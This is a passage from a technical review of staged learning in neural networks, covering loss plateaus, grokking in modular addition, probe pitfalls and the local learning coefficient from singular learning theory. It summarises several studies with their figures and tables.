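Other studies of hierarchical data follow training more closely but measure something less direct than hidden symbols. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of a 150,000-step run on a synthetic grammar whose tokens belong to nested categories. It reports that the network learned the middle-level categories at step 69,000. This date is based on animated plots of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the network processes any context. These plots can show when the network groups similar tokens, but not when it infers the structure of a particular sentence.

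Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, used data from the random hierarchy model and measured how strongly attention patterns depend on the relations between tokens in the tree. This score rose from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6 in the first 5,000 steps, while the networks were still mostly memorising. It then stayed roughly level until about step 15,000, while the networks began to handle new sentences. If the score tracks hierarchical structure, most of that structure appeared before the networks could generalise. But when every sentence has the same tree shape, a token's position determines its place in the tree, so attention that depends only on position can also produce a high score.

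In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences in which they could adjust how far correlations extend. During training, the transformers learned longer-range correlations one level of the hierarchy at a time. This supports the order of Parley's stages in a model that predicts masked tokens from the context on both sides, though for trees of a fixed shape.

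### Hierarchical grammars without an intermediate plateau

Hierarchical data does not always produce a series of plateaus in the loss. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained transformers to predict the last token of four-token sentences, in which one hidden symbol produces tokens 1 and 2 and another produces tokens 3 and 4. The grammars' rules have unequal probabilities, and one parameter controls whether each symbol has many common expansions (a dense grammar) or only a few (a sparse one). The researchers calculated the exact lowest possible loss for a network that uses only token 3 and for one that uses all three preceding tokens.

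With 48 symbols and a dense grammar, the loss fell to the first of these values, stayed there until training had run for about a thousand times as many steps, and then fell to the second. With a sparse grammar, it fell to the lower value in a single drop, even though tokens 1 and 2 offered a larger gain relative to token 3 than they did in the dense grammar.

Dense and sparse grammars also differed in how training time grew with the number of symbols, V. In dense grammars, the time to the first drop grew in proportion to V and the time to the second in proportion to V³. In sparse grammars, the time to the single drop grew roughly with √V. These results are averages over eight grammars, each with its own network, and they depend somewhat on how one dates a drop. For the first drop in dense grammars, the fitted exponent is about 1 when the drop is dated at its halfway point, but 1.45 when it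 is dated at the point where only 10% of the drop remains.

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta did not probe for the hidden symbols. In the sparse grammars, the network might identify the symbol above tokens 1 and 2 at the same time as it learns to use token 3, or slightly later within the same drop. Both cases would appear as a single drop in the loss curve, but probes at closely spaced checkpoints could distinguish them.

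## Features that improve while the loss stays flat

Parley's checkpoints were too far apart to show what changes inside a network during a plateau in the loss. On smaller tasks, researchers can measure the network every few steps, and they have found that it makes steady internal progress while the loss barely moves.

The loss can stay flat and high on all examples before the network has solved the task. It can also stay flat after the network has fitted a fixed set of training examples but still gets new ones wrong. The training loss cannot fall much further by then, although held-out accuracy may still jump much later (grokking).

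### A plateau before the task is solved

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu trained small transformers to add neighbouring numbers. The network reads 16 random numbers from 1 to 16 and a separator, and must then produce 16 outputs:

y₁ = x₁, and y_i = (x_{i−1} + x_i) mod 17 for i ≥ 2.

The main network has one layer and one attention head. It trains on 256 new random sequences at every step, so memorising examples doesn't help and the training loss is practically the same as the test loss. The loss soon reaches a plateau and then drops suddenly.

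On the plateau, the network already gets the first output right, because it only has to copy a number. This partial solution barely lowers the loss. A network that predicts outputs from their overall frequencies has a loss of about ln 17, or 2.83 nats, per output. The training loss averages over 32 predicted tokens, including the random inputs, so learning the first output lowers it by about 0.09 nats, compared with about 1.33 nats for the other 15. Other tasks have partial solutions too. For example, when the task is to rearrange a list, the network first produces the right numbers in the wrong order.

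Where the network can't yet compute the correct outputs, it mostly repeats itself. Within about 50 steps, the share of outputs that equal the next one rises to roughly 0.8, compared with about 0.06 in correct answers. The hidden vectors at different output positions also become nearly parallel. Excluding the first output, their average cosine similarity reaches about 0.95, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Neither pattern is present before training.

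Gopalani and Hu checked whether the network picks up the repetition from its data. They used running totals, a task in which neighbouring outputs are never equal. The network still produced only a few distinct tokens, and the cosine similarity reached 0.8. Transformers therefore seem to learn repetition easily. When every correct output was a copy of the first input, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

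### Attention improves before the loss drops

To produce y_i, the attention head has to find x_{i−1} and x_i. Gopalani and Hu measured how much of the attention goes to the right places:

APM = Σ_{(i,j) in Ω} |A_ij| / Σ_{(i,j)} |A_ij|.

A_ij is the attention from position i to position j, and Ω is the set of position pairs that the task requires. The attention progress measure uses absolute values because the network's attention scores can be negative. Evenly spread attention would score below 0.1.

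The attention progress measure rose from nearly 0 to nearly 0.8 over training, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely decreased, but attention progress increased noticeably, and repetition and cosine similarity declined. The attention pattern therefore began to form before the loss dropped.

The researchers then multiplied the attention scores at the correct positions by a constant from a chosen training step onward. A factor of 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and the cosine similarity peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. Starting at step 25, 50 or 75 also lowered the similarity immediately. Factors of 0.2 and 0.5 made the plateau much longer, and the outputs stayed repetitive throughout.

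Multiplying the scores by 10 also makes the output of the attention layer larger, which might speed up learning by itself. Gopalani and Hu avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they copied the embeddings and attention weights from a trained network, froze them and trained the remaining layers from scratch. These layers learned the task much faster, without a significant plateau. Copying the MLP layer or only the embeddings and output weights did not remove the plateau. Attention is therefore the bottleneck in this task, as the previous-token head partly was in Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments. It is still unclear why the network learns the attention pattern so slowly.

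Large language models go through a similar collapse early in training. Gopalani and Hu gave 100 science questions to Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which generated eight tokens in response to each question. The average cosine similarity between the last-layer vectors was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2, a public model with 7 billion parameters, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint, to about 0.43 at step 600.

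Many of the answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. Identical inputs tend to produce similar vectors, so repetition could explain part of the similarity. The results barely changed when the researchers sampled the tokens at random, which makes this explanation less likely. But the check covers only the collapse and the repetition, and doesn't show that attention progress comes before a loss drop in these models.

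### What nearly parallel vectors do to a probe

A probe can give misleading dates when the vectors it reads are nearly parallel. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, and write each as a shared part plus a part specific to its position:

h_i = m + d_i.

If the specific parts are unrelated, an average cosine similarity of 0.93 means the shared part makes up 93% of the squared length and the specific part 7%. At a similarity of 0.43, the specific part makes up 57%. Only the specific part carries information the probe can use to distinguish one position from another.

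A small specific part can still contain all the information, since a linear probe can subtract the shared part and enlarge what remains. But researchers usually penalise large probe weights. Take a probe that predicts a number from a single direction with variance s², under a penalty λ. It recovers only the fraction

s² / (s² + λ)

of the number's deviation from its mean. With λ = 0.1, this fraction is 0.41 for a variance of 0.07 and 0.85 for a variance of 0.57. The probe would explain 65% of the variance in the first case and 98% in the second, even if both sets of activations determined the number exactly.

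The probe's score could therefore rise at the end of a plateau merely because the vectors spread out. To rule this out, researchers can centre and rescale the activations at each checkpoint before fitting the probe. The problem mainly affects probes that pool many positions. A probe that always reads the same position compares vectors from different sequences, and the cosine similarity between positions within one sequence doesn't show how much those vectors vary.

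### How a transformer adds numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learns to compute (a + b) mod 113. The network trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It quickly reached 100% accuracy on those pairs, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

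The researchers worked out how the finished network does the addition. It treats each number as an angle and adds the angles.

1. The embedding turns a number n into cos(w_k n) and sin(w_k n) for a few frequencies w_k = 2πk/113.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products by the standard trigonometric rules for adding two angles. This gives the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b).
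3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a logit that is roughly a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when c is correct.

This network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, a candidate 8 above the correct answer scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same candidate scores about 1.4, while the correct answer scores 5.

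Nanda and colleagues confirmed the description by removing parts of the logits. The loss got much worse when they removed any of the five frequencies and improved by 70% when they removed everything else.

### Two losses that show the circuit forming

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could use two losses to measure how far the circuit had developed at earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the parts of the logits that represent the sum at these frequencies are kept. It falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies. It rises when the network shifts from memorised answers to the circuit.

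| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The training loss falls during memorisation, then stays flat for about 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. During those epochs, the network replaces one way of producing the training answers with another, but the loss does not show this because both ways give the correct answers.

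Held-out accuracy rises later because the memorised parts still interfere. Suppose the circuit puts the correct answer 3 logits ahead of a wrong one. On a training pair, the memorised parts add to this lead. On a new pair, they might favour the wrong answer by 5 logits, so the network gets it wrong. Once that preference falls below 3 logits, the network gets the pair right. Many pairs can reach this point at about the same time, so a gradual change inside the network can produce a sudden rise in accuracy.

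The memorised parts shrink because of weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly toward zero at every step. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, weaker weight decay delayed grokking, and without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok. With enough training pairs, the training and held-out losses fell together.

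To use these measures, researchers have to know which frequencies the finished network uses, so the measures would miss any that it used earlier and then dropped. They also don't predict when held-out accuracy will jump. The local learning coefficient doesn't require knowing the circuit in this way, which is one reason to try it on grokking.

The phases are also less distinct than they appear in the table. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the same two losses to networks that learn other group operations and found three partially overlapping phases. Grokking again came during cleanup, after the restricted loss had started to fall.

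The winning frequencies may have an advantage from the start. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler network with one hidden layer. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned between the input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others. A version of this competition already takes place during memorisation, although the pairs missing from the training data disturb it. Weight decay then removes leftover noise and refines the frequencies over two further stages.

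### Features that improve at a flat, positive loss

When a training loss is close to zero, it can barely fall further, even if features improve. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (October 2026), Kumar and Sankaranarayanan asked whether features can also improve while the training loss stays flat well above zero. This is possible because a network can be right without being confident. In modular addition with 31 numbers, a loss of 1.5 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% for the correct answer, which can easily be the highest of the 31.

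They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on 768 of the 961 pairs. They tracked the features with the Fourier fraction, the share of the variance in the hidden activations that depends only on a + b. A random direction would score about 0.03. The ideal solution for a closely related type of network scores 0.4, so values well below 1 are normal. At regular intervals, they also fitted a new linear readout on the training pairs alone and tested it on the held-out pairs. This refit works like a probe for the correct answer and does not affect training.

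The researchers used earlier runs to choose the settings and a window of updates, then trained 20 new networks. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, all 20 behaved as follows.

- They got every training pair right at every update.
- The highest training loss was 6.3 to 7.8% above the lowest, which was about 1.5 nats.
- The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.115.
- Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7 and 98.4%.

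The refit first reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 6,500 in every run, while the networks reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665. So for more than 3,000 updates, the features could support much better answers than the network's own output layer produced.

The training method makes a flat loss more likely. Apart from weight decay, each update moves the weights by a fixed distance, however small the gradient is, so they keep moving even when the loss provides little direction. That movement may not be useful, so the rise in accuracy is still informative.

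Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that this combination of features, held-out accuracy and flat loss is possible. In one theorem, the loss stays within 5% of a chosen positive value, however small. The refit is accurate from the first update, while the network itself becomes accurate only at the end. But the proof starts from specially constructed weights and needs p²(p − 1)² neurons, or 864,900 for p = 31. It doesn't show that training from random weights reaches such a state.

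### Where the criteria fail

The result depends on the size of the task and the depth of the network. For most other settings, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a joint criterion based on the stretch around the peak of the training loss where the average of two successive losses stays within about 3% of that peak. At least 75% of the main rise in held-out accuracy must fall in this stretch, and the Fourier fraction of the last hidden layer must rise by at least 0.02 there. The network must also get every training pair right at every check, and its final held-out accuracy must be at least 0.99.

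| Hidden layers | Numbers in the task (p) | Runs that meet the joint criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 9 of 10 |
| 1 | 31 | 4 of 10 |
| 1 | 47, 61 and 101 | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | 31 | 34 of 40 |
| 3 | 31 | 40 of 40 |
| 4 | 31 | 39 of 40 |
| 5 | 31 | 38 of 40 |
| 3 and 4 | 47 and 61 | 9 of 160 |

The networks with two hidden layers missed the researchers' target of at least 37 successes in 40 runs. In all six failed runs, too much of the accuracy gain came outside the flat stretch. The deeper networks passed only after tuning. No run passed with the same settings but 23 numbers, wider layers or a more ordinary fixed-length gradient step. With the more ordinary step, networks still learned to generalise, but their loss fell at the same time.

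In the last row of the table, 155 of the 160 runs met a looser criterion that the researchers had set beforehand. This criterion used windows chosen after each run, allowed the training loss to rise within them, and did not require the model to get every training pair right. Features and held-out accuracy still improved without a falling loss in these runs, but the loss was seldom flat in the stricter sense.

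The researchers also tested transformers. A one-block transformer on 113 numbers met a similar criterion in all ten runs, but its training loss rose by a median of 33% while held-out accuracy improved. The rise came from an added scaling factor that slowly made the network less confident. When the researchers held this factor constant, the loss fell instead and none of nine runs passed. Two-block transformers failed in all 25 runs. In the ten of these runs that used the same share of training pairs as the one-block runs, held-out accuracy rose above 99%, but the networks later began to get training pairs wrong again.

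In the one-block transformer, by contrast, the refit reached 50% held-out accuracy a median of 1,200 updates after the network did. The refit weighted all 56 possible frequencies equally, while the transformer used only 7 to 13 at that point. When restricted to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data, the refit reached 50% a median of 700 updates before the full network. But the network's own logits, restricted to the same frequencies, reached it about as early. The existing output layer could therefore already use these frequencies, and memorised terms were hiding the correct answers, as in Nanda and colleagues' network.

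### Freezing the later layers

In these experiments, researchers observed the delay between features and predictions. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, September 2026) describes creating such a delay deliberately. Kumar trained deep networks to imitate a function that depends on only a few directions of the input. To measure the features, he found the input directions to which the network's output was most sensitive and scored how well they matched those the function depends on. The score is set by the direction the network recovered least well, so it is 1 when the network has found all of them.

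In networks with 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers, one researcher froze every layer after the first and continued to train the first. The loss, averaged over two successive steps, stayed within 5% in almost all runs, while the alignment score rose by 0.38 to 0.53. In networks with 8 layers, training the later layers with smaller steps than the first layer lowered the loss by 8 to 14%. The loss stopped falling when he froze the later layers halfway through a run, and fell again when he unfroze them to train with small steps. Alignment kept rising after he unfroze them.

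The contrast in the loss is modest. When the later layers took steps as large as the first layer's, the median fall was only 4.7%, which would fit within the 5% band. The repeated switching is stronger evidence than the size of the fall, because Kumar changed one thing during a run and the loss changed in response.

The optimiser explains why the loss stays above zero. It is an exact, momentum-free version of Muon, which also moves the weights by a distance that doesn't depend on how large the gradient is. In one dimension, with loss μz² and step length η, the weight cannot settle at z = 0. It ends up jumping between two points, ideally η/2 and −η/2, where the loss is

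μη²/4.

In a linear model with many directions, this jumping can dominate the loss while the error in other directions slowly shrinks. Kumar calculates that, with η = 0.3, an error of size 1 can account for less than 5% of this minimum loss and take at least 443 steps to shrink by a factor of e. The model's direction can therefore improve for hundreds of steps with almost no change in the loss. When he trained the first layer of the deep networks with ordinary gradient descent or Adam, the loss fell. Adding momentum, or using the approximation in the practical version of Muon, also disrupted the combination of flat loss and rising alignment. Results for transformers and image networks are still limited.

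### Why predictions can lag behind features

A feature can affect the loss only if later parts of the network use it. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) gives the exact condition for a final linear layer. The prediction is Wh, where h is the last hidden vector and W the output weights. Any part of h that W maps to zero has no effect on the prediction, however much information it contains.

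More often, the network uses the feature weakly. Let f be the strength of a feature, r how strongly the later layers use it, and ½(1 − rf)² the loss. With r = 0.01, raising f from 0 to 1 lowers the loss only from 0.50 to 0.49. Raising r to 1 afterwards lowers it to zero. Someone judging by the loss curve would place almost all the learning at the second change, although the feature had already formed.

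But the example leaves out what makes the feature grow. Each factor gets only a weak training signal while the other is small, as in the toy model of the induction circuit. The experiments differ in how the feature grows despite this weak signal.

In the moving-window sum, Gopalani and Hu used no weight decay, and the plateau also appeared with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Attention improved slowly from a weak signal, and the later layers learned quickly once they had good attention. The attention pattern was therefore the slow part, and the model did not have a finished feature that it was failing to use. In the grokking experiments with transformers, weight decay favours the general circuit, and the delay comes mainly from memorised terms that outweigh it. In networks with one hidden layer, fixed-length updates keep changing the features, and the output layer falls behind. In the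 frozen networks, the later layers can't adapt.

Accounts of grokking also disagree about whether the features or the readout learns more slowly. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tracks the two separately in several standard examples, including modular addition. It finds that the features improve gradually from the early epochs onward, but more slowly than the readout adjusts to them. This seems to contradict the result from Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks, where a refit readout was 3,000 updates ahead of the network's own output layer. The two studies use different training methods and may also define a good readout differently. An output layer can adjust quickly to its training pairs and still do worse on new pairs than another readout of the same features.

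Held-out accuracy can rise late because the features first got worse, rather than because they improved slowly. *Two Speeds of Learning* also re-examines a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits, in which an unsuitable training set-up made the features worse in the early epochs and so delayed generalisation.

A language model that reads each text only once resembles the model trained on the moving-window sum more than it resembles a model that groks. In grokking, the held-out loss drops suddenly, so plotting it would reveal the change, though thousands of epochs after the circuit began to form. A model that reads each text once has no such gap between its training and held-out losses. The moving-window sum model also had only one loss to track, and its attention pattern improved while that loss was on a plateau.

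## The local learning coefficient as a marker of training stages

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the shape of the loss around the current weights. Its proponents conjecture that this shape changes when the network's internal structure does, even if the loss barely changes. Researchers can use the LLC without knowing the circuit in advance, unlike Nanda and colleagues' two losses for grokking.

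### Counting the ways to keep the loss low

Suppose a network's weights w* are at a minimum of the loss. If the loss may rise by a small amount ε, some volume V(ε) of nearby weights stays within the limit. As ε shrinks, so does the volume:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which equals 1 in simple cases.

For a single weight w with loss w², the loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. With the loss w⁴, V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second by a factor of only 10. The minimum of w⁴ is more degenerate, meaning the weight can vary more without much effect on the loss. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

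The LLC does not measure curvature. Changing the loss from w² to 100w² makes the interval ten times narrower at every ε, which changes c but not λ.

If the loss is a sum of terms that depend on different weights, their LLCs add up. For example, w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A minimum with d ordinary quadratic directions has an LLC of d/2, so twice the LLC (2λ) can be read as a count of effective parameters. The toy model of the induction circuit, with loss ½(1 − abc)², has three weights, but its LLC at a = b = c = 1 is only 1/2, because changes in b and c can make up for a change in a. A higher LLC means that more of the network's weights have to be set precisely, so researchers also use it as a measure of complexity.

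### Estimating the coefficient by random perturbation

Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, Hoogland and colleagues use an estimator that Lau and colleagues had developed:

λ̂(w*) = nβ [ E[ℓ_n(w)] − ℓ_n(w*) ].

Here ℓ_n is the loss on n samples, and E is its average over random weights near w*. The probability of drawing the weights w is proportional to

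exp{ −nβ ℓ_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² }.

A larger nβ favours weights with a lower loss, and a larger γ keeps them closer to w*. Without the γ term, the average loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives the expected learning coefficients, 1/2 and 1/4.

A sampler draws the weights in a chain of small steps. Each step follows the gradient downhill, pulls the weights back toward w* and adds random noise. Hoogland and colleagues studied a small language model and a transformer trained on regression problems, with these settings:

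| Setting | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | 20 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000, the first 1,000 discarded |
| Step size | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| nβ | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| γ | 100 | 13.3 |
| Samples per step | 100 | 1,024 |

Computing the curve for the language model took about 200 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The settings need tuning. The estimate explodes if the steps are too large and doesn't converge if they are too small. If γ is too small, the chain can move to weights with a lower loss than w*, and the estimate turns negative.

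The pull toward w* also makes the estimate depend on curvature, unlike the LLC itself. For the loss aw², the formula gives

λ̂ = a nβ / (2a nβ + γ).

With the language model's settings, the estimate is 0.49 for a = 100, 0.15 for a = 1 and 0.002 for a = 0.01, although the true value is 1/2 in all three cases. The estimate therefore mostly counts directions in which the loss rises steeply. Its changes between checkpoints are more meaningful than its absolute size, but some of them could come from changes in curvature.

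### Why the coefficient should rise when the loss drops

The reason for expecting stages comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate minima. It concerns Bayesian learning, where the learner doesn't move from one set of weights to another but assigns a probability to every possible set. The probability of a whole region of weights depends on its free energy, and lower is better:

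F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss at the region's minimum and n is the number of data samples.

Suppose region A has a loss of 3.00 and an LLC of 50, and region B has a loss of 2.99 and an LLC of 60. In the formula, B's lower loss counts 0.01n in its favour, and its greater complexity counts 10 ln n against it. These terms are equal when n, the number of samples, is about 9,100. At 8,000 samples, the formula makes A about 19,000 times as probable as B, and at 10,000 it makes B about 2,700 times as probable as A. A small, steady increase in data can therefore move nearly all the probability from a simple solution to a more accurate and more complex one, which lowers the loss and raises the LLC.

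The formula also allows transitions in which the LLC falls while the loss stays flat. If two regions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC has the lower free energy.

Gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning in that it keeps one set of weights, and its number of steps is not the number of samples. Hoogland and colleagues treat the Bayesian result as an analogy. In support, they cite an experiment on small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) in which Bayesian learning and gradient descent both switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data. The estimated LLC changed suddenly at these switches. For larger models, the link between degeneracy and development is a conjecture.

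### Stages in a small language model

The language model has two attention-only layers and about 3 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed its LLC curve, computed the slope against the logarithm of the step number, and placed a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero or close to it. The boundaries are therefore plateaus in the LLC curve, and the researchers did not use the loss to locate them. They then looked for changes in the network that matched each stage.

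| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Matching change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses token positions and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
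| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |

Two measurements support the boundary between LM1 and LM2. To test whether the model was predicting from the current token alone, the researchers compared its output with how often each token follows each other token in the training data. The match was closest around the boundary, where the cross-entropy was 0.3 nats above its lowest possible value, and the model's predictions then moved away from these frequencies. The model's position vectors, which encode each token's position in the text, also became useful at the boundary. Setting them to zero had made almost no difference before, but from then on it raised the loss.

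During LM2, the model became much better at completing common sequences of three or four tokens. The first signs of the induction circuit also appeared in this stage, when the heads that would later form it began to write to and read from shared directions in the residual stream. Their attention patterns and the model's output had not yet measurably changed. The LLC curve has no separate boundary for this step. Previous-token attention then rose through both LM3 and LM4, so the boundary between those stages doesn't mark the end of one component's development and the start of another's.

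These stages are barely visible in the loss. It fell by 0.43 nats per doubling of the step number in LM2, 0.47 in LM3 and 0.40 in LM4, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. These are averages over whole stages, so they could hide a short bump like the one Olsson and colleagues saw. The clearest difference is in the last stage, LM5, where the rate was only 0.22.

LM3 is the most surprising stage, because a new component forms while the LLC falls slightly. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible, but they have not worked out a full explanation.

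### Stages in a regression model

The second transformer has about 50,000 parameters and works on a problem with a hidden variable. Each sequence has its own random vector t, and the network sees pairs of an input x and an output

y = t · x + noise.

The model has to predict y for each new x. The vector t is a world state, like the Othello board. The loss is the squared error of the predictions.

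| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Matching change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts zero whatever the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Less robust to large inputs; some weights collapse |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Both changes continue |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

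The network starts by predicting zero, which is the best prediction that ignores the context because t is zero on average. In LR2, it learns to use the earlier pairs, and its predictions become better late in a sequence than early in it. The start and end of this stage are clearly visible in the loss curve, so the LLC isn't needed to find them.

The later stages are better evidence that the LLC marks training stages. Over LR3 and LR4, the LLC falls by 56.4, a third of its earlier rise, while the loss falls by 0.12. The loss falls by about 0.04 per doubling of the step number in each of the last three stages, compared with 0.42 in LR2. The loss curve shows no boundary between LR3 and LR4 or between LR4 and LR5.

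Many of the weights that scale the final hidden vector go to zero during LR3 and LR4. The prediction comes to depend on a few directions, and many other parameters stop affecting the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC. Meanwhile, the network's predictions keep improving on typical sequences but get worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. The LLC therefore reveals a substantial reorganisation that the average loss does not show, but this reorganisation makes the network simpler and more specialised rather than forming a new representation.

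### Repeating the runs and comparing curvature

Hoogland and colleagues trained five language models and five regression models, varying the starting weights and data order within each group. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, but in three of them LM5 split into two stages. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5 with little variation. The stages are therefore not specific to a single run, although all runs within each group used the same architecture and data.

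The last stages are less certain. In the regression model, repeated estimates with different random noise had an average standard deviation of 4.2 over training, larger than the change of 3.56 in LR5. The researchers used the same sequence of noise at every checkpoint, so some of the error should cancel when they compare two checkpoints. They draw no conclusions from the further divisions of LM5, because the estimates for the language model are noisy late in training.

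They also checked whether curvature would show the same stages. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace and largest eigenvalue are common measures of how sharply the loss curves. In the regression model, these measures missed three of the four boundaries. They began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and to rise around step 120,000, while the LLC was falling. The sampling estimate of the LLC depends partly on curvature, but the two can evidently move in opposite directions. The turning points in curvature may still be meaningful, since the researchers looked only for structural changes that match the LLC stages.

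### Following one attention head at a time

The LLC of a whole network combines everything that happens in it. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, give a version for single components. They hold all other weights fixed and vary only those of one component, V. They can also measure the loss on different data, q′. The refined LLC is

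λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim_{ε→0} log₂ [ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ].

Halving the loss limit shrinks the allowed volume by a factor of 2^λ, so specifying weights that meet the limit takes λ more bits. On this reading, the refined LLC measures how much information the component's weights contain about the data.

Wang and colleagues measured the local learning coefficient of each attention head in the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. When they grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched the heads' functions, which they had identified by other means. In the second layer, heads that follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower values at the end of training, while heads that had memorised many common token sequences had higher values.

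At the end of training, two induction heads had nearly the same refined LLC on general text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. The researchers concluded that this head had partly specialised in code, and tested this by removing each head in turn. Removing the code-related head did the most damage to predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. This result supports the measurement because removing heads doesn't rely on the LLC.

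Single-head curves may also help explain LM3. Wang and colleagues report a circuit in which heads in different layers work together to predict common sequences. They expected this coordination to emerge around LM3, when the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model, and to displace some of what the heads had learned about simpler sequences.

The refined LLC is better suited than the whole-network LLC to determining when an attention head forms, because a researcher can plot it beside the head's attention score. But a component's refined LLC also depends on the surrounding weights, which are held fixed during the measurement. If a later layer starts to use a head's output more, changes to that head will affect the loss more, and the head's refined LLC can rise even if its own weights haven't changed.

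### A falling coefficient in grokking

In grokking, the LLC should decrease rather than increase at the transition, because the training loss can hardly fall any further. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC.

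They study modular addition in a network with one hidden layer, where they can derive the LLC on paper. Each hidden neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs and multiplies the result by its output weights:

v (w · x)².

Doubling every weight in w and dividing every weight in v by four leaves the output unchanged. With d inputs and p outputs, each neuron therefore has d + p − 1 directions that affect the output, one fewer than its number of weights. If K neurons do distinct work and the network isn't too wide, the LLC of a typical exact solution is

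λ = K(d + p − 1) / 2.

For addition with p = 31 numbers, d is 62, so each neuron contributes 46. A hundred neurons give an LLC of 4,600. A solution that amounts to 20 distinct neurons would have an LLC of 920, as long as it has no other special symmetries. Solutions that use regularities in the task can thus have a much lower LLC than solutions of the same size that don't.

When two solutions have equal training loss, the Bayesian formula favours the one with the lower LLC by a factor of n raised to the difference in LLC, where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, that factor is a million. Yet networks can stay with the memorising solution for thousands of epochs. Cullen and colleagues explain that the LLC ranks solutions by statistical preference, but the training method determines when the network moves between them. They argue that the ranking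 is still relevant to training because noise can make stochastic gradient descent behave roughly like Bayesian sampling.

In grokking experiments, the LLC estimated from the training data tracks the onset of generalisation and is related to how severe the grokking is under different training settings. The estimate needs no held-out examples, but the result is evidence only of a correlation in time.

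Whether the LLC rises or falls therefore doesn't show what changed in the model. The LLC rises as the regression model learns to use its context, falls slightly as previous-token heads form, and is lower after grokking than before it.

### Estimates away from a minimum

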